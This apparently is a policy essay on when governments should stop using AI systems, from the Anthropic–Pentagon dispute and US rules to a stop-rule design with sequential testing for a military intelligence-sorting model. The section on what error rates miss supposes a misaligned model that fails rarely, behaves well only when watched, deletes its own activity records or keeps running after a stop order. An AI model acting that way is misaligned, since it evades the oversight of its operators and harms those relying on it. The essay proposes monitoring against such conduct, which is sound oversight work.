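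The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes the opinion. The majority held that the 2018 law covers anyone who might manipulate a product so that it refuses to work, whatever the motive. Anthropic could not alter an installed model, but it trained every new version, and the Pentagon could not rely on systems "trapped in amber". The majority also accepted Hegseth's preference for a clean break over a slow review of each use by each contractor.

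A military that buys a commercial model depends on the company that trains the next version, as the majority said, but this is equally true of the companies that replaced Anthropic. The Pentagon singled out Anthropic because it had refused the contract term. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought the law applied only to deliberate subversion. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. That risk could make a supplier less willing to tell the Pentagon that its model isn't reliable enough for some task, which a government would want to know before a failure. OpenAI, one of the replacements, first accepted the Pentagon's terms, then added protections against surveillance after a backlash, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*.

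### After the October statement

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that could reach every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in the second half of November.

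Michael was also less definite in November than the official statement. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that CNBC asked him on 20 November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. He said it was not using it for "war activities", for supply chain work or for the things Anthropic refuses to allow. He may only have been speaking loosely, but his answer does not rule out using Claude for office work, or Mythos for cyber defence.

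A win for Anthropic would probably not bring Claude back into Maven. The Pentagon could still decline to buy it, and its analysts have spent months using other models. Contractors would gain the most. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that contractors relying on Anthropic's models for government work face legal risk and disruption unless the ruling is overturned.

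## Rules for a state's decision to keep using an AI system

Hegseth ended the Pentagon's use of Claude over a contract term. If Claude had instead started to misjudge intelligence reports, commanders would have had no published rule on how many errors should end its use. The clearest government rules on when to stop using an AI system apply to civilian agencies and do not cover war.

### The rule for American civilian agencies

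The main US rule is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), memorandum M-25-21 from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. It covers "high-impact" AI, mostly systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system and assess its impact before using it, then monitor it, train its operators and, where appropriate, let affected people appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to document that they were doing this. If a use falls short, the agency must "safely discontinue" it.

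The default is therefore to stop, but the condition for continuing concerns procedure more than performance. An agency could test and monitor a system, find that it often makes mistakes, and still have followed most of the required practices. The memorandum requires a plan for taking a system out of use when it is not performing "at an appropriate level", but each agency decides what level is appropriate and does not have to do so before seeing the results. The executives in Boulding and colleagues' study had the same freedom when they wrote their own stop rules.

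The impact assessment must include comments from a reviewer who works in the agency but had no part in developing the system. The official who accepts the risk sees the comments before signing. This check is weaker than independent review, because the reviewer may report to the sponsor or gain from the system's success.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive the requirements for a particular system if meeting them would increase the overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must give written reasons, recertify the waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency must also publish a summary where the law allows. No one below the officer can grant a waiver. These are good conditions, but the officer who can excuse a failing system is also the person the memorandum appoints to "champion" the agency's AI goals.

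None of this applies to AI in national security systems, which are roughly the networks used for intelligence, military command and weapons. The intelligence agencies are exempt from the required practices altogether.

### Rules for military and intelligence systems

The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) partly filled this gap. According to *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, by the US privacy organization EPIC, the framework prohibited some uses of AI, identified high-impact uses and set minimum practices for them. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a new memorandum, NSPM-11, published as the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). It rescinds the Biden administration memorandum that accompanied the framework, along with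 "associated guidance", which almost certainly includes the framework. EPIC objects that NSPM-11 provides no framework to replace it.

A new policy for AI in national security systems may replace the framework. Trump gave officials 90 days, until 3 September, to issue it, and asked them to keep it as consistent with the civilian rules as was appropriate. That could extend the duty to discontinue a non-compliant system to military networks. He also ordered a classified annex, so outsiders may not learn everything that replaced the framework.

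NSPM-11 contains one stop rule, which applies to suppliers. Agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the new policy. Under that policy, no company may have the ability to disable an AI system the military depends on, or to materially change it without the government's knowledge. Agency heads can allow exceptions for up to a year and must personally report each one to two White House advisers. Trump signed the memorandum three months after the break with Anthropic. The rule would fit another dispute of that kind, but it does not require anyone to end a contract because a model makes too many mistakes.

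Three other sets of rules apply to defence: the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, the AI strategy Hegseth issued for the Pentagon in January 2026, and JSP 936, the British Ministry of Defence's policy on dependable AI. The table compares them with the two American memoranda and the EU's AI Act.

| Rule | Condition for stopping | Who reviews | Who can waive |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 | A high-impact use doesn't follow the minimum practices | A colleague who did not develop the system | The agency's chief AI officer, with yearly recertification |
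| NSPM-11 | A supplier repeatedly acts against the policy | Nobody independent | Agency heads, for up to a year |
| Directive 3000.09 | A weapon can't finish an attack within the intended time and area | Senior Pentagon officials, before development and before fielding | The Deputy Secretary of Defense, for urgent military need |
| Pentagon AI strategy | None | Nobody independent | A board that can waive requirements not written into law |
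| JSP 936 | No common threshold | Officials in the Ministry of Defence | Senior officials or ministers, by accepting the risk |
| EU AI Act | None for purely military systems | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The stop condition in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, ends only a single attack. The weapon must break off or ask its operator for instructions, but the army can use it again the next day. The directive also covers only weapons, so software that ranks intelligence reports for analysts falls outside it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes counting software as a weapon system if it combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. Even under that definition, a sorting tool that leaves those decisions to people might escape review.

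Trump ordered an update of the directive by early September, and there is no public report that the Pentagon has issued one. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the current version lacks specific testing protocols for AI. A legislative provision summarized by AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, would require the Secretary of Defense to tell Congress about any waiver of the directive within 30 days, including the reasons and expected duration.

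Hegseth's strategy, which is mainly about speed, calls for putting new commercial models into service within 30 days of their public release. It accepts imperfect alignment (models that don't fully do what their users intend) as a smaller risk than moving too slowly. That may be right for some uses, but an army without a rule for withdrawing models can't easily act on evidence that it misjudged one.

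The EU's AI Act excludes systems that states use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. But once the Act's duties for high-risk civilian systems apply, a hospital or employer that has reason to think such a system presents a risk will have to suspend it and inform the supplier and the authorities.

### The 2027 defence bill

Congress could fill some of these gaps in its annual defence bill. The Senate version for 2027, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *S. 4784* (2026), would make the review of autonomous weapons a legal requirement. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), human operators would have to be able to supervise the systems, intervene and shut them down. The systems would also need a fail-safe that returns control to people, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of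 target. The Pentagon's test office would check that systems work against an enemy who adapts, although the administration has proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds.

These provisions would give operators a way to stop a system but would not require anyone to decide in advance when to stop it, which is harder. The same committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026) reports that the bill also directs the Pentagon to prepare for using AI agents "at scale and speed".

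The proposal that would most help a stop rule work may be a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, because a threshold depends on somebody counting what went wrong. Such a record would let the users of one system learn from failures elsewhere. The House Armed Services Committee also included an AI incident reporting programme in its draft.

By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act, but the Senate still had only its committee's version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Lawmakers were still proposing additions in late November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The AI provisions could change or disappear before the bill becomes law.

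### A design for one system

Suppose an army at war uses a language model to sort intelligence. Each day the model reads 1,000 reports, such as intercepted messages and descriptions of drone footage, and marks each as urgent, routine or irrelevant. Analysts read the urgent reports first and seldom reach the ones marked irrelevant. The army's intelligence branch chose the model and argued for it, so it is the sponsor. The army could not use any of the rules in the table to decide when to stop using the model.

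The army should write the criteria before it fields the system. It should first define a serious error, such as marking a warning of an attack as irrelevant or a report about a civilian building as evidence of a military target. It should then measure how often analysts make the same errors without the model. If analysts make them in 4% of reports and the model makes them in 3%, suspending the model could do harm. The measure also has to respond quickly, unlike the Iraqi laws in the 2007 benchmarks, so the army should count sorting errors rather than wait to see whether the war goes better.

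The reviewer should work outside the chain of command. She could belong to the legislature's audit office or to a standing body of people with security clearance, with a budget that the defence ministry can't cut. She would need direct access to the model's records. Every day she would draw a random sample of reports and have experienced analysts sort them again without seeing the model's answers. Someone else should take over after two decisions. She wouldn't command anybody, and the rule would set out what happens when the system misses its criteria. The official who can grant a waiver would answer for ignoring the rule.

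The army's authority to use the system should expire unless a minister renews it. A reasonable sequence would be:

1. For 30 days, the model sorts reports alongside analysts, who don't act on its answers.
2. For 60 days, one headquarters relies on it for a fifth of its reports.
3. The whole army uses it, with a new decision every 90 days.

At each renewal, the sponsor would have to submit a current forecast of what the system will contribute, because Sony Ericsson's managers often judged late-stage projects on old forecasts. If the minister did nothing, the work would pass to the fallback.

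*Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, describes a Pentagon memorandum on defences against drones. The memorandum already encourages military officials to grant time-limited approvals when testing shows that the risk is low or manageable. But it also requires officials who refuse a request to explain why in writing, and it treats delay as an operational risk. That may suit a defence against drones over a base at home, but for the sorting model, the official who wants to continue after a missed criterion should have to give the written reasons.

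A waiver would last 14 days. The defence minister would sign it personally, name the criterion that the system had missed, explain why the fallback was worse and list what would change before the waiver ended. The reviewer and a legislative committee would receive it within 48 hours. A second waiver for the same problem would need the head of government's signature. Both American memoranda allow a year before anyone must reconsider, which is far too long for a war, since a one-year waiver granted at the first Gallipoli landing would have outlasted the campaign.

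Finally, the army needs a fallback that it has practised using. Once a month, it could switch the model off for a day and sort reports with a second model and a larger team of analysts. This would show how many reports they can handle and how long warnings are delayed, and would update the estimate of the error rate without the model, which the army needs for its criteria. The second model should come from another supplier, but the army would still need the analysts, because two models trained on similar material may make the same mistakes.

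The US government already has part of this. The Pentagon has signed up other suppliers for its classified networks, and NSPM-11 orders faster buying from several companies. But the Pentagon needed more than seven months to stop using Claude, which suggests that having other suppliers under contract does not guarantee a ready replacement.

### The sequential test

The reviewer needs a way to tell a bad system from a good one that has been unlucky. Suppose the army decides that a serious-error rate of 1% is acceptable and 3% is not. Suppose it also accepts a 5% chance of suspending a system whose rate is really 1%, and a 10% chance of clearing one whose rate is really 3%.

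The statistician Abraham Wald developed a suitable test for the US military during the Second World War. It keeps a running score of how much better a 3% error rate explains the results than a 1% rate. An error is three times as likely at 3% as at 1%, so each error adds 1.10, the natural logarithm of 3. A sound output is slightly less likely at 3%, so each one subtracts 0.0204, the natural logarithm of 0.99/0.97.

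The army suspends the system when the score rises above ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.89. The reviewer clears it when the score falls below ln(0.10/0.95) = −2.25. She keeps sampling while the score is between the two limits. Like the boundaries in a clinical trial, these limits allow for her repeated checks of the results.

Three errors in the first 20 outputs give 3 × 1.10 − 17 × 0.0204 = 2.95, so the system stops. The table shows the results for other numbers of errors.

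| Serious errors so far | Suspend if the latest error came by output | Clear if no further error by output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | 111 |
| 1 | Never | 166 |
| 2 | Never | 220 |
| 3 | 22 | 275 |
| 4 | 77 | 330 |
| 5 | 132 | 385 |

The test usually reaches a decision after around 200 outputs, while a test with a fixed sample size would need nearly 400 to give the same protection. If the reviewer checks 40 outputs a day, a bad system will typically run for about five days before she suspends it. If it produces 1,000 reports a day and 3% contain serious errors, it will have made about 150 such errors by then. Checking 200 outputs a day would shorten the delay to about one day, so the number of analysts available for checking largely determines how much harm a bad system can do.

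After each clearance, the score should go back to zero. Otherwise 1,000 sound outputs would take it to about −20, and a model that then deteriorated could make 21 serious errors in a row without being suspended. But each restart gives a good system another chance to fail by bad luck. With a false-alarm rate of up to 5% per round, the chance of at least one false alarm could reach 40% over ten rounds. The army could lower the rate to 0.5% after the first clearance by raising the suspension limit to 5.19, but the test would then take nearly twice as long to catch a bad system.

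A new version of the model should also start from zero, and go back to working alongside the analysts for a few days.

The reviewer should count every error, even when several share a cause. If the enemy adopts a new code word and the model misreads ten messages containing it, she has found one weakness but should count ten errors, because the analysts received ten wrong answers. The common cause matters for repairing the model and for deciding whether a waiver limited to other kinds of message would be safe.

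### What error rates miss

Misalignment is a different problem from ordinary unreliability. A misaligned model pursues something its users did not intend, and it can do so while sorting nearly every report correctly. The sequential test is a poor way to detect misalignment.

The failures may be rare. Suppose the model acts against its users in one output out of 10,000. A sample of 111 outputs would have about a 1% chance of including one, so the reviewer would almost certainly clear the system. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, she would have to check about 30,000 outputs, which would take about two years at 40 a day.

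Copies of a model may also fail at the same time. Suppose the army runs 500 copies, and each fails on average once in 1,000 days. If the copies fail independently, one fails every two days on average, and the analysts learn what to expect. If a single condition sets off all of them, nothing may happen for years, and then all 500 fail on the same day. The long-run error rate is the same in both cases, but the reviewer gets a warning only in the first. The attack on Hugging Face suggests that copies of a model can fail together.

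Some failures surface late. A model that slightly plays down reports of enemy losses could make a ceasefire look less attractive for months without any single report looking like a serious error. Tests may miss other failures. The condition that triggers a failure might arise only in a real battle, or a model that can distinguish tests from real use might behave well only when watched.

The rule therefore needs triggers for single events as well as a limit on the error rate.

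| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The reviewer confirms that the model took an action outside its permissions | Suspend every copy of that version |
| The model alters or deletes records of its own activity | Suspend every copy and preserve what remains |
| The model carries on after an operator orders it to stop | Cut its network access, then suspend every copy |
| Activity records go missing for more than 12 hours | Use the fallback until the records are complete again |
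| The supplier or another user confirms a dangerous fault in the same version | Use the fallback until a repaired version passes the tests |

A single unauthorized action can justify suspending a model because a misaligned model is much more likely to take one than a sound model is. Suppose the army thinks there is a 2% chance that its model is misaligned. A misaligned model has a 20% chance of taking an unauthorized action in a given month, while a sound one has a 0.5% chance of doing so because of an ordinary fault, such as a badly configured account. After one such action, the chance that the model is misaligned is 0.02 × 0.2 / (0.02 × 0.2 + 0.98 × 0.005), or about 45%. These figures are guesses, since nobody has measured the real ones, but the army would have reason to stop and investigate even if they were off by a good deal.

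The sponsor might use the time needed for confirmation to argue. When an operator reports an event, the army should immediately limit the affected copy to reading reports. The reviewer would then have 24 hours to decide whether the event happened as described. If she has not decided by then, the suspension should begin. Some suspensions will be mistakes, which is another reason to keep the fallback in good order.

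These triggers still can't catch a model that misbehaves without leaving a trace. To guard against such a model, an army depends on work done before fielding, such as that of the embedded evaluators, who have access to models during training. It can also limit what the model is able to do. A sorting model doesn't need to send messages or change files outside its own workspace, and an attempt to do either would be easy to recognize.

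### Objections to a stop rule in wartime

An enemy who knew the threshold could try to trigger a suspension by planting false messages that confuse the model, then attack while the analysts are working by hand. The state can reduce this danger by telling the public that the rule exists and who can waive it, while keeping the numbers secret. The reviewer and the legislative committee would know them.

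Even an enemy who knew the numbers would not know which 40 of the day's 1,000 reports the reviewer had drawn. It would have to fool the model about 75 times in a day to put an average of three errors into the sample. An enemy that can do that is already influencing what the analysts read, which gives the army good reason to stop relying on the model. Single-event triggers are easier to exploit, since an enemy who broke into one copy could make it do something unauthorized, but the army would want to take a system off its networks in that case too. The enemy gains from a shutdown to the extent that the fallback is worse than the model, so practicing with the fallback every month reduces that gain.

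Commanders are more likely to object that stopping the system will lead to deaths. This can be true, depending on the fallback. Suppose every ten serious errors lead to one death, so a good model (1%) causes one death a day and a bad one (3%) causes three. There is an 80% chance that the model is good. The army will use it for 100 days, the test takes five days, and for simplicity a suspended model never returns. The table gives the expected deaths.

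| Policy | Fallback costs 2 lives a day | Fallback costs 4 lives a day |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the model whatever happens | 140 | 140 |
| Apply the stop rule | 127 | 169 |
| Never use the model | 200 | 400 |

With the better fallback, the rule saves about 13 lives, even after accounting for good models that the army suspends by mistake. With the worse one, it causes about 29 extra deaths, because even a bad model is better than that fallback. The commanders' objection would then be correct, and the army should set a higher threshold or improve the fallback first. The army therefore has to measure the fallback before it writes the criteria, because until then commanders who object are only guessing that they have the worse one.

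The same figures support a short waiver during an emergency. If an attack is under way and the fallback would be much slower for the next two days, the minister can let the model run for those two days. The objection does not justify keeping the waiver open after the attack ends.

A third difficulty is that units may hide incidents, particularly if they like the system or expect blame. For ordinary errors, the reviewer's sample solves much of this problem because it doesn't depend on the units' reports. For single events, the system should send its records directly to the reviewer in a form the unit cannot edit, and missing records should count against the system. The army should also protect people who report promptly and punish concealment. One model is American civil aviation, where pilots send confidential reports of near misses to NASA, which does not regulate them.

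A reviewer can detect concealment from the number of incidents a unit reports. If similar units report an average of three incidents a month, a unit that reports honestly has about a 5% chance of having none in a given month, and about a 0.25% chance of having none for two months running. The reviewer should visit a unit that reports none for two such months in a row. She may find that it has learned to use the system better than the others, which could then learn from it.

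Leaders can repeal their own rules, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Trump removed the 2024 framework with one sentence. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that in September 2026 the Department of Homeland Security revised its AI directive so that its chief AI officer can waive any requirement in it, including the list of prohibited uses. The officer must document the reasons and comply with law and government-wide policy. But a lawyer quoted in FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* said that a waiver needs no independent review or notice to Congress and has no expiry date. "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule," he said. Anthropic could also rewrite its pledge to pause without anyone else's consent, and the pledge lasted less than two and a half years.

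A rule is harder to remove if it is set by statute, as Hegseth found with the Pentagon's test office. The law could also delay any repeal or loosening for 90 days and require the government to publish the change when proposing it, without the secret numbers. A leader whose system had just missed a threshold would then be too late to rewrite it and would have to use the waiver.

The office's case also shows the limit of this reply, since an administration can leave a duty in place and remove the staff who carry it out. A legislature could respond by releasing the sorting model's annual funding in quarterly parts, each only after it had received the reviewer's latest report. If the government cut her staff until she could no longer write one, the model's funding would stop too.

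A legislature that supports the leader can still repeal all of these rules, and in wartime it may be willing to. In 2007 the US Congress would not cut off money for soldiers who were already fighting. Cutting off money for an AI system should be easier when a tested fallback is ready, because the soldiers would still receive their intelligence. Without a fallback, members who voted to stop the system would face the same accusation as in 2007, that they were abandoning the troops.
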